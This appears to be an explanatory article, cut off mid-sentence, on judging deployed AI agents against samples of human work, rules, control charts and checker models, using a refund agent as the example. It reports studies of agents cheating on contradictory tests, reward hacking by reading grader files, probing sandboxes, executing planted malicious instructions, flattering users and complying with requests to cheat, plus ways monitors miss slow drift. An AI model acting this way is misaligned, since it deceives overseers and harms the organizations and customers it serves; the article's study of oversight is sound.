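# Using samples of human work as the reference for judging deployed AI behavior

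## What a human reference sample is and how one is collected

A human reference sample is a set of tasks from an AI system's real workload that people also carry out, so that an organization can compare their behavior with the AI's. The people's results serve as the expected distribution, which is how often workers in this job make a given choice and how widely they differ. The method applies to deployed systems, in particular agents, which are language models that use software tools to act without a person approving each step. An agent's mandate is the set of instructions, rules and limits under which the organization deployed it. A deviation is a difference between what the agent does and what its mandate requires, and it is covert if the agent's output does not reveal it.

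In an invented example, a retailer has an AI agent that handles 50,000 refund requests a month. The retailer picks 400 of them at random and has 20 workers redo 20 each. It then counts the refunds granted outside policy in those 400 requests. The workers grant 8 (2%) and the agent grants 16 (4%). If those rates held for the whole month, the agent would grant about 2,000 such refunds, while people would grant about 1,000.

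AI researchers do compare models with people, but usually before deployment. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 conference articles that introduced benchmarks, or standard tests, for large language models. Only 32.4% included a human baseline (146 of the 451 answers in the review's codebook, which has slightly more answers than there are articles). Bean and colleagues present benchmarks as a way to find problems before deployment, and researchers assembled most of the tasks specifically for the tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 17.1% used any random sampling. The retailer could learn little from a human score on such a test about how its own staff would handle its own refund queue.

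### How peer comparison works among employees

The method most closely resembles peer comparison among human staff, in which a supervisor compares one worker's pattern of decisions with those of colleagues who handle similar cases and looks into large differences. *Customer Refunds and Incomplete Sales Transactions*, a training scenario that the US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General provides for the department's auditors, describes a typical case. A manager at a military grocery store, who still works shifts as a cashier, suspends a sale while the customer fetches a checkbook from the car. That is normal, but 80% of this manager's suspended sales never resumed, and the manager had 90% more of these unfinished transactions than the other cashiers. The auditor concludes that as much as $15,000 could have gone missing in three months.

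The comparison only works if the cases are alike. In *Peer Comparison or Guideline-Based Feedback and Postsurgery Opioid Prescriptions*, a randomized trial, researchers emailed surgeons whose patients had gone home with more opioids than guidelines recommend. Each email gave the share of colleagues in the same specialty who had a better record that month (61% on average) and the range those colleagues prescribed for each procedure. Comparing surgeons within the same specialty and procedure makes it more likely that a remaining difference comes from the surgeon and not from the patients.

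Google automates a version of this. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that has searched the company's access logs since 2018 for insider threats, such as an employee who abuses legitimate access or an intruder who has taken over an employee's account. The software scores each event by how unusual it is for a person with that role, team and set of contacts. A filter then discards high-scoring events if several people with similar coworkers did similar things, since they probably had a shared business reason. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes compromising several people is much harder than compromising one.

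### Why copies of one model cannot serve as peers

That assumption fails for an AI workforce. An organization usually runs many copies of the same model in parallel, and these are correlated instances, meaning they tend to make the same choices and the same errors. Whatever leads one copy of the refund agent to pay outside policy, such as a gap in training or a misread clause, is present in all the others. Each copy therefore looks normal compared with the rest, and a filter like Google's would discard the alerts that matter.

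Copies of the same model can all behave the same way. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) reports an experiment with teams of three agents running on the same model, each with its own coding task. Every task had five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating, for instance by writing code that returns the wrong answer for that one input. Each team also had a scripted fourth member. In the teams where this member stayed silent, none of the 60 Claude Opus 5.5 agents cheated, while all 60 GPT-5.6 Sol agents and all 60 Gemini 3.6 Flash agents did. A supervisor who compared the GPT-5.6 Sol agents only with one another would have found no outlier. Peer comparison would be worse for some other models, which cheated about 80% of the time, because the honest agents would stand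 out. The researchers built these tasks to force the choice, so the rates do not carry over to ordinary work, where copies may also be less uniform.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, put a number on the overlap. They had agents answer questions with two options and found that the errors of same-model agents correlated at about 0.70, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. For N agents whose errors correlate at ρ, the equivalent number of independent agents is

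N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten agents at ρ = 0.70 give 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4, so a thousand copies provide hardly more information than ten. The measured values stayed flat from 5 agents to 40. Those measurements mostly used small open models answering quiz questions, so the figure for a refund agent could be quite different.

A ceiling exists regardless of that setting, however. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) derives a limit of 1/(σ² + γν²) for the information from agents as their number grows, where σ² is the noise common to all the agents, ν² is the variance of each agent's own error in reading the evidence, and γ is the correlation between those errors. If the agents share a base model and γ is above zero, adding agents or varying the prompts more will not remove the shared part of their errors.

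Two models can agree more often than chance predicts without sharing a fault, because both succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) concludes that whether agreement is "too much" depends on the baseline chosen for independence. The supervisor cannot tell from the copies alone whether they agree because a case was easy or because they share a fault. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that correlated failure can look exactly like corroboration, and recommends checks by different methods, including human review and fixed rules. People provide a comparison group from outside the model altogether. Agents built on another model help somewhat, though Begin and colleagues still found an error correlation of 0.40 across models.

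### Collecting the sample

Before drawing any cases, the organization writes down the behavior it will count, specifically enough that two people can check a case and agree. For example, it might count "refunds for which the file, at the time of the decision, showed none of the grounds in the policy" rather than "bad refunds." The behavior must be an action that both workers and the AI can take and that the records capture. Defining it first also stops the organization from looking at the results and then choosing the behavior that makes the AI look best or worst.

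The retailer then draws tasks at random from work the AI agent has already finished. In the example, each of the month's 50,000 requests has a 1 in 125 chance of being selected. Random selection lets the retailer generalize from the sample to all the requests. PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence from the US board that oversees company auditors, permits auditors to pick out large or suspicious items for testing but does not let them project those results to the whole population. Models sometimes infer that they are being tested and act differently, as *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out. Because the retailer samples only finished work, the agent cannot behave well just for the sampled cases. The retailer should also draw from the payment system's list rather than the agent's own notes, since an agent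 that conceals a refund could leave it out of the notes too.

Next, each task has to be restored to its starting state: the customer's message, the order history, the account as it stood that day, and the policy then in force, with every trace of the agent's decision removed. This is difficult, and Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had the same problem in a procedure that used no human workers. To forecast how often a newer model would misbehave after release, they sampled past ChatGPT conversations at random, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the newer model write the next reply. Most forecasts were fairly good. The worst, for a behavior they call calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute this error mainly to imperfect restoration, and estimate that with a perfectly restored environment their largest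 error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

They could make that diagnosis because they also had the new model redo its own conversations and compared the result with its real record. The retailer can do the same by running the agent again on its own 400 cases in the restored environment. If the rate is far from 4%, something is probably missing from the files, and the workers' 2% is suspect too.

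Who should redo the tasks depends on the reference population, the wider group of workers the sample represents. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human cognition, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a question about human ability in general, but for refunds the relevant people are trained refund staff. The framework also recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI, which applies to refunds too.

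The retailer assigns cases to workers at random, so that nobody gets all the hard ones, and no worker sees the agent's answer. The PCAOB standard cautions that observation can change how people perform a procedure, so the sampled cases should look as much as possible like the rest of the queue. It also helps to record the conditions under which the workers handled the cases. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of people in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. Without such a record, the retailer may not know later whether a gap came from the workers or from the set-up.

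Coders now apply one set of rules to 800 decisions, 400 from the workers and 400 from the agent, without knowing which is which. The agent's prose style would probably reveal which decisions are its own, so the retailer can show the coders only the amount paid, the stated reason and the documents in the file.

The agent and the workers handled the same requests, so an unusually hard batch affects both rates. A supervisor can start by reading the cases where they disagreed, such as a request that the agent paid and a worker refused.

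### Tasks that resist the procedure

Live conversations are the hardest work to sample because a customer's second message depends on the reply to the first. Once a worker answers differently from the agent, the rest of the recorded conversation no longer applies. Simulated customers can respond to the worker, but they behave differently from real ones. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which covers customer-service agents in commercial use, 89.0% of real conversations contained at most 50 words from the customer, against 22.4% of simulated ones. Human annotators still mistook 15 of 50 simulated conversations for real ones. A single simulated conversation can therefore seem real even when the whole set misrepresents the workload, and a comparison of rates depends on the whole set. Another option is to stop the recorded conversation at the moment of decision and have the worker take only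 the next step, much as Williams and colleagues did with their models. This method misses any deviation that builds over several exchanges.

Some tasks have effects that a human worker cannot repeat, such as sending a payment or deleting a file, so the worker has to do them in a copy of the system where actions have no outside effect. Such a copy is easy enough to imagine for refunds. It is harder for an agent that negotiates with suppliers or repairs a running server, because the state of the outside world was part of the task and may not have been recorded.

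Excluding confidential data removes cases from the pool before the random draw, which is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues left out enterprise customers, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and traffic from other programs that call the model directly, and they caution that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. A human reference sample also requires people to read the cases. Staff who already have access to customer accounts can read them, but outside contractors often cannot, so the retailer may have to accept a sample that contains none of its most sensitive requests.

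### Re-performance and review

In reperformance, a person does the task without seeing the AI's answer, while in review, the person checks that answer. Auditors already make this distinction. The PCAOB defines reperformance as independently performing procedures that company staff originally performed. It treats inspection separately, as examining records, for example to find evidence that someone authorized a payment.

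A human reference sample needs re-performance, in which workers handle the cases themselves instead of reviewing the agent's decisions. A reviewer who sees a $40 refund with a plausible explanation may well accept it, but that does not show how many workers would have granted the refund on their own, so there is no human rate to compare with the agent's 4%. Review also leaves weak evidence that it was done well. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) reminds auditors that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review works, and that they have to look at what the reviewer did to find and investigate differences. Re-performance does not show which of two different answers is right, so someone still has to review the disagreements against the mandate.

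### Average worker or individual worker

The retailer can use its data to check whether the agent's rate differs from the human average and whether the agent would stand out among individual workers. These two questions can have different answers.

In the example, the agent grants refunds outside policy in 4% of cases, and the staff average 2%. Whether the agent would stand out depends on how much the workers differ from one another. If every worker has a long-run rate close to 2%, the agent is laxer than anyone on the team, and a supervisor would notice a colleague like that. If 15 of the 20 workers never grant such refunds and the other five do so in 8% of cases, the average is still 2%, but the agent has a better record than a quarter of the staff.

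Peer comparison among employees is mostly about individuals. The email to the surgeons showed them where they stood among colleagues. Outliers are also fairly common among people. In *Design and Implementation of an Opioid Scorecard for Hospital System–Wide Peer Comparison*, at least 10% of prescribers in each of the five largest specialties were outliers on at least one measure, so an agent that stands out on one measure of many is not unusual by human standards. The average also matters because the agent's rate applies to all 50,000 requests, while one lax worker affects only that worker's share.

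The two questions also need different data. The 400 human decisions give one estimate of the average, but they include only 20 decisions per worker. Since only 8 refunds were outside policy, at least 12 of the 20 workers made none of them, whatever their long-run habits are.

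## The case for using people as the reference

Comparing copies of the refund agent with each other cannot expose a fault they all have, so the retailer needs a comparison from outside the model. People's mistakes tend to come from haste, tiredness or self-interest, while the agent's come from its training and its prompt, so a person and the agent are less likely than two copies to go wrong on the same request. People also follow norms that nobody wrote into the instructions. Courts and employers already judge conduct by what a competent person would do, so it seems natural to hold an AI system to the same standard when it takes over the job.

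### Errors with different causes

A second decision-maker reveals more of the agent's mistakes when its own mistakes have different causes. The agent granted 16 refunds outside policy among the 400 sampled requests. Suppose the retailer has a second decision-maker handle the same requests, then reads only the cases where the two decisions differ. Another copy of the agent might repeat 14 of the 16 mistakes, leaving 2 for the retailer to find. A worker who makes such mistakes in 2% of requests, for unrelated reasons, would repeat only about 0.3 of the 16 on average, so the retailer would find nearly all of them. Real workers probably fall between these two cases, since a badly worded clause can mislead both people and models, and workers who ask a chatbot for the answer lose much of the advantage.

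People seem to differ from one another more than copies of a model do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of 20 players chose between two identical roads in each of 40 rounds. A road became slower as more players took it, and an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. In one version, each player read before every round which road had been less crowded the day before, along with a warning that many drivers would see this and switch to that road.

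Six all-human groups that received this message split about evenly and averaged 61.8 minutes. Groups of 20 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini averaged about 96 minutes, because nearly all the agents stayed on the crowded road, expecting the others to switch. The warning caused most of the delay. In groups of 50 agents, the average was 64 minutes with the tip alone and 95 with the warning added, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching.

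The individual records show that the human groups stayed balanced because some people usually took the recommended road and others usually avoided it. These habits persisted from the first half of the game to the second. Only 11 of 120 people took the recommended road in fewer than 10% of rounds, compared with 98 of 100 agents.

The paper's title refers to the opposite choices that people and agents made in mixed groups. Ezaki and colleagues put another 240 people into 24 groups of 20 players, each with 5, 10 or 15 agents. The agents kept avoiding the emptier road, while people took it in 65% of rounds with 5 agents, 83% with 10 and 91% with 15, compared with about half when they played only with other people. In the groups with 15 agents, people averaged 44 minutes and agents 80.

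This complicates the use of people as a reference, because the human rate depended on who else was playing. Something similar could happen with refunds if customers learn which stories get a refund from the agent. The workers would then face requests that the agent's past decisions had shaped, and their refund rate might not match the staff's rate before the agent arrived.

The road experiment is limited evidence about models in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also tended to avoid the emptier road after the warning, but their groups did not settle on one road. The all-human and all-agent groups played at different times and with different incentives. Every prompt also included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the agents to outguess one another.

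### A bias that every model shared

Comparing models from different companies may not reveal a fault they all share. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice and measured how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. Human answers did so in 39% of cases, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the lowest model was 38 points above the human figure and the highest was 55.

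The models therefore endorsed users between 77% and 94% of the time, and even the lowest rate was about twice the human rate. Without the human answers, a reader might have taken the model at 77% as a sensible baseline and worried about the one at 94%.

However, the human sample was unusual. According to the 2025 preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. The researchers note that these answers probably reflect American norms. Readers or editors had also selected them, so the figure for randomly chosen people may not be 39%.

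The rates also cover only answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the user's action. A typical model gave such answers to 885 of the 3,027 requests, and the set of requests differed for each model. The retailer's design is stronger here because the workers and the agent decide the same 400 requests and the comparison includes every decision.

Cheng and colleagues also report a starker contrast, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases, against 0% for people. But the human figure was zero by construction, because the researchers had chosen posts that the community had already judged against the poster. The comparison therefore shows that models often contradict a human verdict, but it doesn't measure how much more lenient they are than people across all such disputes.

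People may approve an answer that they would never have written, which is an argument for re-performance. In two of the team's experiments, participants rated the quality of flattering answers about 9% higher than that of critical ones, even though people giving advice endorse users much less often. This evidence is indirect, because the participants were, or imagined themselves to be, a party to the dispute they were reading about, and a refund supervisor would have less reason to enjoy the agent's answer.

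Human and AI errors can share a cause. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers have pushed models toward flattery by training them on what users like. If so, the fault began with human preferences. People are still a useful comparison because those who give advice behave differently from those who receive it, but a retailer should not assume that its workers have none of the agent's faults.

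### What a mandate leaves out

No refund policy can list everything a decent employee would or would not do. Suppose the policy allows the agent to ask for a photo of a damaged item, and the agent asks in 30% of requests while workers ask in 5%. The workers may know that photos are for doubtful cases and that many honest customers give up when asked for one. The agent would pass a check against the written policy, so only the comparison with workers would prompt the retailer to ask whether these photo requests are putting customers off.

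Employers seldom write down the norm that employees should not lie for the boss's profit. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how people and language models handle requests to tell such lies. They recruited 390 people as principals, who wrote instructions for a human agent and a machine agent on reporting the results of ten die rolls. Each principal would earn 1 to 6 cents per roll, depending on the number reported.

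Another 975 people then acted as agents, and so did GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. The human agents could earn a 5-cent bonus for each report that matched what the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money. Some principals wanted the agent to cheat fully by reporting a six every time. Llama complied with 79% of those requests and the other three models with 98%.

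People complied with 42%, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the study. GPT-4's rate in that direct comparison was 93%, slightly below the 98%, partly because the comparison included instructions that principals had written for people. The gap between people and GPT-4 remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and gave GPT-4 those meant for people.

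Llama, at 79%, was the closest of the four models to the human agents. The other three were at 98%, more than twice the human rate. Without the human agents for comparison, a supervisor would have seen only that Llama differed from the other models, and might have investigated it for failing to follow instructions.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the study with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The final sample had 695 principals and 869 human agents. The table shows what agents did when the principal wanted them to declare nothing.

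| What the agent declared | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of the income | 35% | 35% |
| Part of the income | 39% | 4% |
| None of the income | 26% | 61% |

People and GPT-4 were equally likely to stay completely honest, but people who went along with the request usually softened it, while GPT-4 nearly always carried it out in full. Counting only how often each group reported honestly would have shown no difference between them. The retailer should likewise record how much each worker and agent paid out, not just whether they granted the refund.

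The difference was also much smaller when principals asked for honesty: 90% of people declared everything, and GPT-4 did so in 94% of its reports. Only 145 of the 1,390 instructions in the tax game were to cheat fully. A random sample of ordinary work may contain few situations in which people and an AI agent behave differently.

The researchers then added reminders to try to reduce cheating. Even with a general message about fairness and integrity, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 complied with most requests for full cheating in the die-roll task. The most effective reminder, placed at the end of the principal's instructions, said that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls under any circumstances. Someone had to spell out, for this particular task, a norm that many people applied without a reminder. A company can write such reminders only for the norms it has thought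 of, and a human reference sample can help it find the others.

This matters more when instructions are vague. In another experiment by the same team, 95% of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", only about 15% chose the fully honest setting. A manager who tells a refund agent to "reduce refund costs" may likewise not specify how far it should go. Giving workers the same requests and the same instruction would at least show how far staff would go.

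The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well comply at different rates. The human agents were Americans recruited online who could earn at most a dollar or so in bonuses, and an employee whose job is at stake might be more obedient or more careful. In the experiment, 42% of people cheated in full when asked, so an AI agent that matched the human rate would still cheat often.

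### Which people set the standard

British law already uses human drivers as the standard for self-driving vehicles. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to write principles for assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government's research report *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that "careful and competent" is also the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely.

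A careful and competent driver is not necessarily an average one. When the government opened a consultation on draft principles in June 2026, it promised a higher standard than the average human driver (press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety*, 2026). *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes a second aim in the Act, that roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The average matters for that aim because it implies a comparison with actual traffic, including careless drivers.

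The retailer needs both comparisons too. It should compare the agent with the average of the staff who would otherwise do the work to find out whether using the agent will lead to more refunds outside policy, and with competent staff to find out whether the agent is good enough for the job.

The choice can change the result. Suppose, as before, that five lax workers account for the whole 2% and the other 15 never grant such refunds. An agent with a rate of 1% would do better than the current staff as a whole, but worse than the 15 workers whom the retailer might regard as competent.

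The retailer has to define "competent" before it sees the results, using criteria other than the behavior it is counting. It could require six months in the job and a passing grade in the last training course. If it instead removed the five lax workers after seeing their refunds, the human rate would be zero by construction, as it was for the Reddit posts. The agent would then look worse than it should, because the retailer would have removed every human mistake but kept all of the agent's.

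How often people do something does not show whether they should do it. Reading messages at the wheel would not be careful driving even if most drivers did it. Similarly, the fact that workers grant 2% of refunds outside policy does not entitle the agent to do the same. The Act also sets a level of safety, which a vehicle could presumably meet while braking or changing lanes quite differently from a person. The retailer, too, has to decide whether the agent should act like competent staff or only produce results that are at least as good.

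### A difference is a reason to look

The main objection to using people as the reference is that an AI agent can differ from them without doing anything wrong. The agent that asks for more photos might be better at spotting fraud. The models in the die-roll task did what their principals wanted, and whether that was a deviation depends on what the deploying organization had told them to do. Cheng and colleagues say explicitly that they measured how common flattery is and did not try to define how a model should ideally behave.

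This objection is right, but it defeats the method only if the retailer treats a difference as proof that the agent did something wrong. Supervisors do not usually do that with people. The grocery manager's unfinished sales might have had an innocent explanation, so they were grounds only for examining the transactions. The retailer can use its sample similarly, to choose which of the agent's decisions to examine.

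Comparing the agent's decisions with the workers' helps the retailer find breaches if they are more common among disagreements than among the agent's decisions overall. Suppose the agent commits 16 breaches in 400 requests, and the workers repeat 4 of them, decide the other 12 requests correctly, and differ from the agent on 38 of the remaining 384. The retailer then has 50 disagreements to read, and 12 of them, or 24%, contain a breach by the agent, compared with about 4% of decisions picked at random. Reading an eighth of the files would uncover three quarters of the agent's breaches.

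In 38 of the 50 disagreements, the agent would still have followed policy. In 4 of those 38, only the worker broke policy, since the workers granted 8 refunds outside policy and the agent granted only 4 of the same ones. In the other 34, the policy may have allowed both decisions, for example a refund or a replacement. A retailer that counted all 50 as faults would overstate the agent's breaches about threefold.

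The method would also miss the 4 requests on which the workers made the same mistake as the agent, so agreement with people does not prove the agent right either. The retailer could find such mistakes by checking some of the requests on which the workers and the agent agreed. For a rule as clear as "no refund without a listed ground," it could check all 400 decisions against the policy and find all 16 breaches without having workers redo any requests.

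The human decisions are most valuable where the policy gives no rule, as with the photos. The person who reads those cases should be able to record that the mandate does not settle them. The retailer then has to decide whether 30% is acceptable and, if it is not, write a rule about photos that the agent can follow.

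## The case for judging AI against rules, records and other models

The argument for using rules is that once the retailer has a rule about photos, software can apply it to all 50,000 requests a month, so people no longer need to redo 400 of them. The retailer deployed the agent under a policy and needs to know whether the agent followed it. On this view, the workers' habits are irrelevant and may even be a poor standard, since people break the rules too.

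The human sample also covers only 0.8% of the month's requests. If the agent does something seriously wrong five times a month, the sample has about a 4% chance of including any of those cases. An automatic check can run on all five before the money leaves the account.

The retailer could check the agent's work against written rules, against the agent's own record, or against the decisions of a different model.

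### Rules that software can apply

Software can check a rule only if the records show whether the agent followed it. For example, it can check "never refund more than the customer paid" but not "treat customers fairly." The organization logs each action the agent takes and runs a program that flags every breach in the log.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, used this method to measure reward hacking, in which an agent earns credit by exploiting weaknesses in how its work is checked. Thaman gave 13 models computing tasks that they could complete honestly or by taking shortcuts. One task was to search a large log for certain records. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found the answers in a file meant for the grading software and copied them. The result was correct, so a test of results alone would have passed it. But the run broke a rule against reading the folder that held the file, and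 the program flagged it.

The share of runs flagged ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When the mandate is this clear, a rate of 13.9% is bad regardless of what people would have done.

Thaman read 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flags were false alarms, all borderline, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. With no misses in 50 runs, the true miss rate could still be nearly 6%, which is higher than the exploit rates of eight of the 13 models. Thaman describes the reported rates as lower bounds, since future models may find exploits that match none of the current rules.

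The exploit rates of the two models at 0% also rose, to 1.8% and 1.2%, on harder versions of the tasks. These increases are too small to be conclusive individually, but no model's rate fell. If agents cut corners mainly on hard tasks, that is a reason to check every task, because a small sample may contain few hard ones. Rules can also help prevent shortcuts. When Thaman blocked them, for example by restricting which files the agents could read, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before.

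Fixed rules can also work on more routine tasks. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) followed 200 agents built on nine models through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. They told each agent which files it needed and defined two behaviors in advance. "Curiosity" meant opening any other file in the task folder. "Probing" meant going beyond the folder, for instance by searching the rest of the system or trying something the environment blocked. Agents showed curiosity in 23% of the 3,600 task runs and probed in 18%.

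A language model rated every task separately and agreed with the rules on 98.9% of tasks for curiosity and 98.4% for probing. Two raters who each flagged a random 23% of tasks would agree on about 65% of all tasks by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.97 for curiosity and 0.95 for probing. A human reviewer checked 50 tasks and agreed with the rules on all of them.

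These figures show that software can apply a precise definition reliably, but not that the behavior it defines is a problem. The researchers told the agents that the extra files were not part of the task but did not forbid opening them. A new employee might also look around the folder. Jiang and Colditz studied only agents, so it is hard to say whether 23% is high.

Some mandates contain far more rules than a refund policy. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of whether agents exceed their authority. One language model extracted 150 provisions from eleven legal instruments, and a second linked them to specific points in the test tasks where an agent might overstep, so researchers can count the runs that breach each provision. But the test's designers had to choose those points in advance, and they kept only tasks in which at least two of eight trial runs went wrong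 at one of them. The resulting rates are therefore weak evidence of how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

### Correct results reached in the wrong way

A rule-based check is only as reliable as the log it uses. An agent's own log usually records what the agent reports about itself, one action at a time. If the agent runs a script, the log shows a single command and none of the files the script opens.

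In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) recorded agents from the outside by logging the requests that each agent and all its programs made to the operating system. They ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test of the result. Two of the researchers then read the records of these runs and flagged 16 of the 88 combinations (18.2%) for activity unrelated to the task and 15 (17.0%) for reaching the result without the guidance that the developers had supplied.

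| What the researchers found | Combinations, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Contacted network services that the task did not call for | 8 |
| Read the test files used for grading | 6 |
| Explored the surrounding system | 5 |
| Ignored some or all of the guidance files | 14 |
| Took the result from a stored solution | 2 |

Some combinations appear in more than one row, and a single run out of three was enough for a flag, so the share of individual runs may be lower. The flags also vary in seriousness. In one task, the agent had to find invented entries in a bibliography. The guidance said to look up each entry's identification number, but the agent judged three entries partly by how odd their numbers looked. It was right and passed all nine tests, but the same shortcut could miss an invented entry with a normal-looking number.

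A refund agent could make correct decisions without opening the policy, or after reading parts of a customer's account that it didn't need. Coders would miss this if they compared only the amount, the reason and the documents with the human reference sample. To find it, the retailer would have to log the steps that workers take, not just their decisions.

People assigned those flags, and software might not have been able to. In a separate security test, Bühler and colleagues used fixed rules instead. They planted malicious instructions in the guidance files, and the agent carried them out in 18 of 25 runs. The rules detected 14 of those 18 and raised no false alarms in the 32 runs without malicious behavior. In all four missed runs, the agent changed the same setting, which could later send code to an outside server. The change broke no rule because it stayed inside the folder where the agent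 was allowed to write. The researchers note that a custom rule could detect it, but someone would have to think of that rule first.

### The agent's own past

A control chart needs no definition of correct behavior. It compares what the agent does today with what it did during an earlier reference period. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the standard version, which Walter Shewhart developed for manufacturing. The supervisor picks a number to track, records it over the reference period, and calculates its mean μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how much it usually varies. The chart then has two limits:

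μ − kσ and μ + kσ.

A value outside the limits triggers an alarm. A larger k means fewer false alarms but more missed changes, and k = 3 is a common choice.

The refund agent handles about 1,667 requests a day. At a rate of 4%, it grants about 67 refunds a day outside policy. If the daily number varies only by chance, σ is √(1,667 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 8, so the limits for k = 3 are 43 and 91. If a software update raised the rate to 6%, or 100 refunds a day, the chart would probably signal on the first day. At 4.5%, or 75 a day, the count would usually stay inside the limits, but a cumulative chart, which adds up small daily excesses, could detect the rise over time.

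But if the agent has granted 4% since the retailer switched it on, the mean is 67 refunds a day and the chart shows a stable process. Workers given the same requests would grant about 33. The chart misses the fault because it was already present during the reference period and so became part of the standard.

Jiang and Colditz's agents are an example of how this could happen. They probed in 17% to 19% of tasks throughout, so a chart based on their first tasks would have shown nothing unusual. Curiosity, which meant opening unnecessary files, fell from 32% in the first six tasks to 19% in the later twelve. A chart might well have raised an alarm about that drop but not about the probing.

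A control chart also has trouble with legitimate change. Helm and colleagues simulated a group of agents that learned from one another while the correct answers to some questions changed. With fixed limits, the chart raised repeated alarms although the agents were only keeping up with new facts. Recalculating the limits from recent behavior removed most of these false alarms. However, because these limits move with the agents, the chart can miss a harmful change that happens slowly enough. Helm and colleagues prove this for their method under certain assumptions, and they conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect every slow, deliberate change. The simulations were simple and used an old model, GPT-4o mini, but a better model would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from recalculating the baseline.

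For the retailer, a new returns policy or the weeks after Christmas could shift the numbers with no fault in the agent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other possible sources of change, including the model, its tools and feedback from users. It recommends designing monitoring and validity together, so that someone first decides which quantity matters and the monitor then tests whether that quantity stays stable. A chart does only the second step. The retailer could instead center its chart on the workers' rate of 2%, which it would need a human sample to know. The upper limit would then be about 50 refunds a day, and the chart would raise an alarm from the start.

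### A different model as the checker

A second model can make judgment calls on every request, including those that no rule settles. The retailer could run all 50,000 requests through another company's model and read the cases where the two models disagree. This reveals more if the models make different mistakes.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Looking only at wrong answers excludes agreement on correct ones. However, some wrong options are more tempting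 than others, and people might also cluster on those.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Even the best available checker may therefore miss many of the agent's mistakes because it would make the same ones.

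Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. If the retailer's agent is more accurate than its checker, many of the disagreements between them will be the checker's mistakes.

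Recent models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for equivalent independent agents, three such judges are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent ones. A mistake in the answer key would count as an error by all three, so the true correlation may be somewhat lower.

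A correlation of 0.56 would matter a great deal for refunds. Suppose the agent is wrong on 4% of requests and the checker on 8%. The share on which both are wrong is

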